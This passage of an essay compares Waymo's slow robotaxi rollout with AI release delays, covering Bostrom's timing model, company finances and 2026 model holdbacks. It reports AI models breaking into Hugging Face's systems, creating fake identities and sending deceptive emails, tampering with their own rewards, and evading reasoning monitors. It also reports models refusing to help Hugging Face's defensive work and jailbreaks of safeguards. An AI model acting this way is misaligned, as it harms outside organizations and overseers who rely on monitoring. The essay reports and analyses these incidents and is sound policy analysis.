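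Waymo's record allows a rough estimate of how many injury crashes a delay would cause now. Its fleet drives about 312 million miles a year. If it stopped for a year and human drivers covered the same miles, there would be about 970 more injury crashes, including about 60 serious ones. The number is smaller if the passengers would have driven themselves, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car. If that share is the same everywhere, the estimate falls from 970 to about 400.

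Zipper also objected that convenient robotaxis will make people travel more. If the cars are 20 percent safer but total driving grows by 30 percent, crashes rise by 4 percent. His arithmetic is correct, but with an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes per mile, injury crashes would increase only if each mile taken from a human driver led to more than four extra Waymo miles. He suggested that cities could save lives more cheaply with speed limiters and better streets. That is a good argument for doing those things, but cities can do them without keeping Waymo out.

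### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because refusing the operation is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and aging.

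In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent a year, and live an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it has probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

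That model allows only a choice between now and never. Bostrom's later models let the risk fall as safety research advances and calculate how long to wait. The basic trade-off is simple if we ignore the years people live before the launch, which matter little beside 1,400. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. Another year is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 2.5 percent of its current value, for example from 80 percent to above 82 percent. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because rapid progress soon reaches the point where further waiting isn't worth it, and very slow progress never justifies much waiting. Caring less about the distant future, or being averse to gambling with one's life, also lengthens the wait.

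Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once the actual system exists, because researchers can then study it directly, and to slow down again after a year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

He also models safety tests, which have much the same weakness as the clean runs above. In his model, a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes a test 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent chance passes 80 percent. A few passes can rule out a terrible system but can hardly tell these two apart.

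Haggstrom's main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and anyone who cares about them should accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom made that argument himself in 2003. Bostrom says openly that he considers only people alive today, and in online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he apparently added that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

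The 97 percent figure mainly shows what follows from valuing only life-years. The argument for a short, well-timed pause is more useful because it holds over a wide range of Bostrom's assumptions, but it still depends on his guess that safety research will speed up at the right moment.

### What carries over from cars to AI

RAND's argument works for cars because the harms are small enough to add up and weigh against later benefits. A few more deaths in the first years are justified if they lead to many fewer later, and society survives to benefit. Much of the harm that AI does, such as wrong answers and faulty code, can be weighed in the same way, and for these an early release with quick corrections may well be best. An AI catastrophe is different because it could prevent society from ever reaching the years in which the benefits were expected.

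RAND also assumes that use makes the technology safer. With AI, both attackers and developers learn from use, and developers can't learn from harms they never see. A car that is 10 percent safer than the average driver is by definition better than what it replaces, but a new AI model may not be, because it could pose dangers that no person or earlier model did.

Delay also has different consequences in the two cases. If a city turns away robotaxis, its residents keep driving at the old risk, whereas customers of a developer that holds back a new model for two months lose only the improvement over the previous one. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a two-month delay would mean about ten million deaths, but only if the system could prevent those deaths as soon as it came out. He doesn't expect that even of systems just short of general human ability, because new treatments have to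 go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

A developer can continue its research while it tests a finished model for longer, so delaying a release need not delay the eventual cures by much. Bostrom's own plan puts the pause between having the system and deploying it widely. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change the launch date.

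## Could an AI company afford to wait as Waymo did?

An AI company with Anthropic's finances could probably hold back a finished model for one to three months without serious trouble, and has enough money to survive a year's delay. It could not wait several years, because it has committed to spending that only fast growth can pay for. Waymo could wait because Google's profits covered its losses, and for most of the wait it had nothing ready to sell.

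### What the slow path cost

Google spent little at first, $1.1 billion from 2009 to the end of 2015, or about $157 million a year. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech* took the total from Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit against Uber, in which a Waymo financial analyst testified about the program's cost. The redactions in the public transcript missed only one dollar amount, the $1.1 billion in a question from Uber's lawyer. Waymo wanted damages based on that sum, so it had no reason to understate it.

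Waymo later raised a little over $3 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in October 2024, about $11 billion in total. Alphabet took part in all three rounds and led the last, although people often call this outside money. In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, including the new money (Waymo, *Accelerating our global growth*, 2026). Alphabet (2026) disclosed that it had supplied the "significant majority" of the $16 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026), Alphabet's share was reportedly $13 billion, which would mean other investors supplied $3 billion.

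Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets, which also holds its internet service and other ventures. Other Bets lost $14.6 billion from 2019 to 2021, according to Alphabet (2022), and another $16.1 billion from 2023 to 2025, according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. The earlier losses include those of the AI laboratory DeepMind, which Alphabet moved out of the division in 2023.

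| Money | Amount | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Google's spending, 2009–2015 | $1.1 billion | Partly included in Other Bets' losses for 2014 and 2015 |
| Investment rounds, 2020–2024 | about $11 billion | Includes Alphabet's own money, and became part of Other Bets' losses as Waymo spent it |
| Investment round, February 2026 | $16 billion | Mostly Alphabet's money |
| Other Bets' losses, 2019–2021 and 2023–2025 | $30.7 billion | Includes Waymo's losses and those of every other venture in the division |

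Adding up the whole table would count much of the money twice, once when investors put it in and again when Waymo spent it. By the end of 2025, Waymo had probably spent most of the $12 billion in the first two rows, plus whatever Alphabet gave it between 2016 and the first round in 2020. Other Bets' losses set only a loose upper limit for the years they cover. They include a non-cash charge of $2.1 billion for Waymo employees' stock, which Alphabet recorded in late 2025 because Waymo had become more valuable.

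Waymo has almost certainly not made an annual profit yet. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo could have been profitable that quarter only if the rest of the division had lost more than $2 billion. In February 2026, the private-company research firm Sacra estimated Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year, or about $17 a ride. Investors' $126 billion valuation was about 355 times that annual revenue.

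Waymo's patience has still paid off on paper. Fintool's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion at $126 Billion Valuation* (2026) put the company's value at $45 billion in October 2024 and, excluding the $16 billion in new funding, at $110 billion sixteen months later. But those valuations depend on expected profits, and Waymo has not yet shown that robotaxis can earn them.

### Profits from elsewhere

Other Bets lost about $3.6 billion in 2015, equal to about 15 percent of the $23.4 billion in operating income that Computerworld reported for Google that year. By the third quarter of 2026, the losses had more than doubled in dollars but fallen to 5 percent of Alphabet's operating income of $40.6 billion. Alphabet could more easily afford Waymo's slow rollout as the rest of the company grew.

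Investors had expected these projects to lose more. Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's chief financial officer, told Lashinsky (2017), in *Overseeing Google's 'Reasonably Sized' Other Bets*, that they had assumed losses of $10 billion or $11 billion a year before Alphabet began reporting the projects separately. Even if shareholders had been unhappy, they could not have forced a change, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes.

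Pedro Pacheco, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that Google's cash gave Waymo "the comfort to take a somewhat cautious pace of growth," whereas other companies may be tempted to move too fast to justify themselves to investors (Meyer, 2024, *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business*).

Alphabet is still rich enough to do this. On its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, its chief financial officer reported $73.3 billion of free cash flow for 2025 and $126.8 billion in cash and securities. But Waymo now relies more on outside money, and in October 2026 it took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Later that month, Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value in a day, nearly four times what Waymo is worth. Analysts blamed the search business rather than Waymo, but Hong points out that shareholders had also just punished the company for how much it spends.

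### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic has no such parent. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. At that rate, it spent as much about every six days as Google's car project had in its first seven years. Without stock pay and charges for a program that matches employees' donations, Anthropic would have made a profit of about 15 percent of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes.

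Anthropic's spending commitments constrain it more than its losses do. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. Only $70 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If the remaining $825 billion fell due evenly over the following nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year. Its revenue is currently $68 billion a year, which also has to cover staff pay.

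However, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate with no revenue. It has also grown much faster than it planned. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, it aimed to reach $30 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 and did so eight months early. By the third quarter, its revenue was more than twice that target. It could have lost all of its growth since the spring and still met its original plan if it had not signed contracts in that time on the assumption that the growth would continue.

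OpenAI seems to have less financial room to wait. In late April 2026 Axios relayed reports that the company had missed its own targets for revenue and users, and that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether it could pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. In the autumn of 2025 an investor, Brad Gerstner, had already asked Sam Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. Altman replied that revenue was well above that figure and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares.

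Both companies have also been preparing to go public. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and planned to list on Nasdaq. AP reported on November 2 that the listing was expected later that month. At OpenAI, Friar and Altman reportedly disagreed about the timing. A share sale raises money that could pay for a delay, but the new shareholders will have bought a company that was growing 47 percent a quarter, and they will see its results every three months.

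### What a delay would cost

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the company finishes a new flagship model but delays its release while still selling its older models. Its revenue starts at $5.65 billion a month, the third-quarter average, and would otherwise have grown 20 percent a quarter. I chose a rate less than half the latest one because growth had already slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. In the simplest case, revenue stays level during the delay and then jumps to where it would have been.

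If *R* is the starting monthly revenue and *g* is the growth factor for one month, a delay of *d* months costs

*R* × [(*g* − 1) + (*g*² − 1) + … + (*g*ᵈ − 1)].

Here *g* is the cube root of 1.2, or about 1.063. The table also includes two less favorable cases. In the first, growth resumes after the delay but from the lower level, so the company stays behind. In the second, some customers leave, and revenue falls 5 percent a month until the new model comes out. All figures are revenue lost within twelve months of the start of the delay.

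| Delay | Level sales, then a full recovery | Level sales, and the company stays behind | Sales fall 5% a month, then a full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $0.4 billion | $6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Three months | $2.2 billion | $16 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Twelve months | $35 billion | $35 billion | $54 billion |

Without a delay, revenue for the year would be about $103 billion. A one-month delay with a full recovery costs less than the $600 million that Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters. If the company never catches up, the same delay costs about fifteen times as much as it would with a full recovery. For a short delay, whether the company catches up matters far more than whether a few customers leave.

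The estimate depends heavily on the growth rate. At 47 percent a quarter, the first column becomes $0.8 billion, $5.1 billion and $104 billion. The estimate is probably too pessimistic in assuming that growth stops completely, because customers can keep finding new uses for a model they already have. It also counts lost revenue rather than lost profit. A company that serves fewer requests needs less computing power, and Anthropic could drop some of the expensive short-term capacity that led to its loss.

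Customers can leave quickly. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Several business leaders told Axios that their technology departments avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. The median leader stays on top for only seven weeks, so even a delay of a month or two could leave a company selling the second-best model. But customers who leave can also switch back. Within about six months, Google overtook OpenAI, Anthropic drew more attention than either, and OpenAI then used its programming tool to close much of the gap.

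Google has come closest to testing the twelve-month row. Its 236-day gap between full-size models covered the entire third quarter of 2026, and its cloud revenue that quarter was still more than double the figure of a year earlier. This is encouraging for anyone who favors waiting, though Google kept releasing smaller models, and its cloud business also rents computers to other AI developers. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the quarter after the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5.

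A full year's delay would hurt Anthropic but probably not bankrupt it. If its costs kept growing 20 percent a quarter while its revenue stayed flat, it would spend about $106 billion and take in $68 billion. The $38 billion gap would use up about a quarter of its reserve, and building its own data centers would use more. In a second year the gap would be about $152 billion, and the money would run out. Anthropic could last longer by cutting costs, but the contracts it has signed greatly limit how much it can cut. It would also need lenders to keep trusting it after it had stopped growing.

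Under the same assumptions, OpenAI would also lose about 13 percent of one quarter's sales from a three-month delay with a full recovery. If Friar's reported worry was justified, OpenAI would have more trouble absorbing the loss. A company would lose fewer customers if its rivals waited too, which is part of the appeal of a joint slowdown.

### The rivals that closed

Waiting might also protect a company from a disaster that would cost it far more than a few months' sales. People who hold this view usually point to Cruise.

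General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, reportedly for a billion dollars, and pushed it to grow fast. In August 2023 California's utilities commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise already had services in Phoenix and Austin and was expanding into Houston, Dallas and Miami. Eight days after the vote, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet because one of its cars had collided with a fire engine.

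On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise had not told the agency about the dragging when they first met about the crash. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

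Cruise went back to testing with safety drivers in 2024. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

The crash alone does not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. They had driven about five million miles without a driver, and human drivers in the places where Waymo operates have about one crash that kills or seriously injures someone over that distance. Waymo had driven seven million miles by about the same time. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a better than one in five chance of driving that far without a serious crash. Meyer wrote in 2024 that Waymo had avoided its rivals' accidents through "superior safeguards or mere luck", and he was right to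 leave the question open given the evidence at the time. Waymo has since had 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, which shows that luck was at most part of the explanation.

Cruise's handling of the crash did at least as much damage as the speed of its rollout. How fast a company expands doesn't determine whether it is honest with regulators. Cruise might have faced a shorter suspension if it had reported the crash fully on the same day.

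Uber's case is clearer on safety. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber stopped its tests for months. In December 2020, it handed the self-driving unit to a startup called Aurora and invested $400 million in the combined company. By then Uber had been losing billions of dollars a year and the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for rides, so it had strong reasons to sell even without the crash. Uber recovered and now works with Waymo.

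Argo AI closed without any comparable crash. Ford put $1 billion into the Pittsburgh startup in 2017, when it was two months old, and Volkswagen later invested too. Argo usually kept safety drivers in its cars and began driverless operation in Miami and Austin only in May 2022. It closed that October, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Argo could not attract new investors, and Ford no longer wanted to pay for a business whose profits looked many years away.

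Apple had plenty of money and took few risks on the road, but it did no better. It canceled its car project in February 2024, after years of expensive work, and had never tested on public roads without a safety driver.

Only Waymo survived of these five programs, and it was one of three, with Argo and Apple, that had no crash that halted their work. If the survivor had been chosen at random, there would still have been a 60 percent chance of it being one of those three, so the cases are too few to establish that caution helps a program survive. They do show that one serious crash can end a self-driving program, particularly if the company isn't open about it. Argo's closure also suggests that a cautious company needs an owner willing to fund it for years, which Anthropic and OpenAI lack.

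### Who punishes an unsafe release?

Customers played little part in punishing Cruise or Uber. Regulators stopped Cruise before its riders had much chance to leave. Neither the woman its car dragged nor Herzberg was a passenger, so even a rider who cared only about personal safety might have kept using the service.

AI companies depend more on their customers' judgment, and there is little sign that customers punish unsafe releases. Axios attributed the changes of leader in 2025 and 2026 to better benchmark results, a popular programming tool and Google's cash, and did not mention safety. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The case led OpenAI to add parental controls the next month, but ChatGPT still had twice as many weekly users in October as in February. Grok also kept its audience after its abusive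 output in July 2025.

Business customers may be stricter, since a model's failures can harm them directly. A bank whose coding agent leaks account details has a strong reason to change suppliers, and it can do so within days if it has no long contract. Developers therefore have a good commercial reason to make their models reliable for paying customers. They have much less reason to worry about a model that helps a stranger attack a hospital, because those customers lose nothing and the developer has no equivalent of the California permit that Cruise lost.

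## What happened when frontier models were held back?

Developers have several times kept a finished model from the public because they thought it was dangerous, and in June 2026 the US government intervened over two more. The delays lasted from 13 days to almost nine months. None did obvious lasting damage to the company, but only some produced evidence about whether the model was safe to release.

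### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user typed in, on February 14, 2019, but released only the smallest of four versions. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the smallest. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released a second version in May, a third in August and the largest on November 5.

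In the meantime, OpenAI worked with four research groups to study how convincing the text was, how people might misuse it and whether software could detect it. By November, OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, and the company had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not have recalled any of the four versions because all were open-weight, but releasing the smaller ones first gave it the chance to stop before releasing the full model.

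The delay kept other researchers from studying the full model, and it didn't keep the technology scarce for long. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Many people also suspected that OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 was a publicity stunt. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar complaint about Anthropic seven years later, and traced the combination of safety warnings and limited access to OpenAI's "early playbook". The comparison fairly describes the marketing, but OpenAI was guessing about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic's model had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in real software.

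### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. The company was concerned that the model would make large cyberattacks more likely (Fortune, 2026), so it gave access only to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. These included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 groups that maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. It promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and pledged $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*).

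By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the first 50, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching the flaws. The number of flaws patched is not in the announcement. An attacker with a comparable model could still exploit any that remain unpatched, so it is hard to say how much safer the nine weeks had made anyone.

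Anthropic also wrote on June 2 that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor any other developer it knew of had yet built. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to everyone. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Testers had spent the weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, so the June 2 statement was at best out of date. Anyone who used it to estimate how long the model would stay restricted would have been badly wrong.

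The public waited 63 days. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months of June 2. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra three months after that date, on September 3, and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, Ruberry reported.

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model, but its revenue still more than doubled that quarter.

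### An order asking for up to 30 days

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order calls for less than the usual summary suggests. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, gives that summary, describing the order as setting up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government 30 days before their public release.

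The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This period would come before the first limited release, which may itself come well before the public one. A company that gave officials access for a week and its partners access for another week would be within the terms. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

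The framework applies only to a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous only because of its abilities in biology would apparently not qualify.

Nothing in that section of the order, it states, authorizes a mandatory license for releasing AI models. The government could still use its powers under other laws, and it used one ten days later.

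The departments had 60 days to design the framework, and the leading companies agreed to it at a White House meeting on August 4. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, although no one can withdraw them once they are released.

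OpenAI has followed the process at least once. Sam Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra before its release and stressed that the review was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). Anthropic promised in June to submit its future models. Outsiders can't check how many other models have been reviewed, or how much of the 30 days officials use, because the test is classified and the framework is unpublished.

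Other voluntary testing is also inconsistent. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release, but Anthropic reportedly didn't give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left it out (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after it went on sale. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version for approved organizations. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

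The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards against misuse ("jailbreak" them) (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Amazon had alerted officials (cited in Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). Amazon was also one of the companies using Mythos Preview under Glasswing.

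Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed how serious the weakness was. It said the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

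The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gave the best argument for the government in its newsletter *AISN #75*. It argued that Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous for the public without safeguards, so if people could easily get around them, the public had in effect received the dangerous version. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much the bypass unlocked, and Anthropic, which wanted its product back, is the source of most of the published detail on that.

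The government had also tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic, but this early access didn't prevent a recall three days after release. After thousands of hours of testing, another week or two probably wouldn't have revealed this particular weakness.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic agreed to give officials early access to future models, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. Bove concluded that the market had returned to where it was before the order.

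Customers lost access to Anthropic's best public model for 19 days without warning. Harvey thought companies buying AI would now have to consider which government could switch it off. Anthropic's third-quarter sales show no sign that many did.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it gave about 20 companies a preview, and Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

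The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer the center's questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after 13 days. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release, but a White House official denied this and said that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

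The official was right that OpenAI could legally have refused. But OpenAI had just watched the government remove a competitor's model from the market, so the request was probably harder to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. OpenAI publicly objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and people defending computer systems.

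Without the limited preview, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 would have been 64 days instead of 77.

### Pauses in training

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, on their own while trying to complete a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

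OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and to monitor more of what its models do. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to the company's research and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

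Anthropic paused some training too. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards in an outside company's test, gained access to real computer systems. On August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute reported a case from its own testing, in which it counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails.

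Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause that covered only the higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which its unreleased models practice tasks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31. During the pause, Anthropic built software that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. It also stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models until the testers agreed to new precautions.

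An earlier slowdown at Anthropic received much less attention. In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use, including tasks that were broken and tasks where a model could earn its reward by cheating. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. The experiment is good evidence that a pause can improve safety if a company knows what it wants to fix.

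None of this visibly slowed Anthropic's releases. The company published its account of the pause on August 31 and released Fable 5.1 the next day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

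OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protections. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

On August 7 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI stopped any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and began the release two days later. A spokesperson told Forlini that extra safety work and the pause after the Hugging Face incident had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

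OpenAI separated Astra's most dangerous abilities from the rest. At first, only a small group that included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Paying customers received the model within days, but with safeguards that block harmful requests and monitoring that can stop a task. Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos in much the same way.

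OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would be slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once. An attacker who got past the refusals would still face OpenAI's other protections, including software that looks for suspicious requests and stricter limits for high-risk accounts.

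The monitoring relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor did. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules in the first place, but one of OpenAI's main ways of watching its models was getting worse as the company released its most capable one.

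The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they might interrupt harmless tasks, even some unrelated to cybersecurity, and would prevent some real defensive work. Hugging Face had already run into this problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it respond to the attack by OpenAI's models. It used an open-source Chinese model instead.

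### Weeks beside Waymo's months

| Model | Who held it back | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Announcement to release of the full model | almost nine months |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Limited release to a public version with safeguards | nine weeks |
| Fable 5 | US government | Suspension to return | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Limited preview to public release | 13 days |
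| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Warning about a possible "Critical" rating to first release | 27 days |

Astra's 27 days are not a pure delay, since OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway.

These periods overlap in length with Waymo's invitation-only periods in new cities in 2026, which lasted from six weeks to nearly eight months. GPT-2's staged release lasted longer still. But Waymo has been much slower with a new kind of driving. It opened freeway rides to the public 22 months after it first offered them to employees, and its freeway pause in the summer of 2026 lasted more than three times as long as the Fable suspension.

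Waymo also learns more from each stage about the next one than AI developers do. Its invited riders take the same kinds of trips, in the same cars and on the same streets, as the public will later. The Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to search their own code and had good reasons not to misuse it. Their nine weeks of work helped protect important software, but that work couldn't show how well Fable's safeguards would hold up against millions of strangers. Astra's first customers had it for only a day or so before the next group did, which was too short to reveal rare faults.

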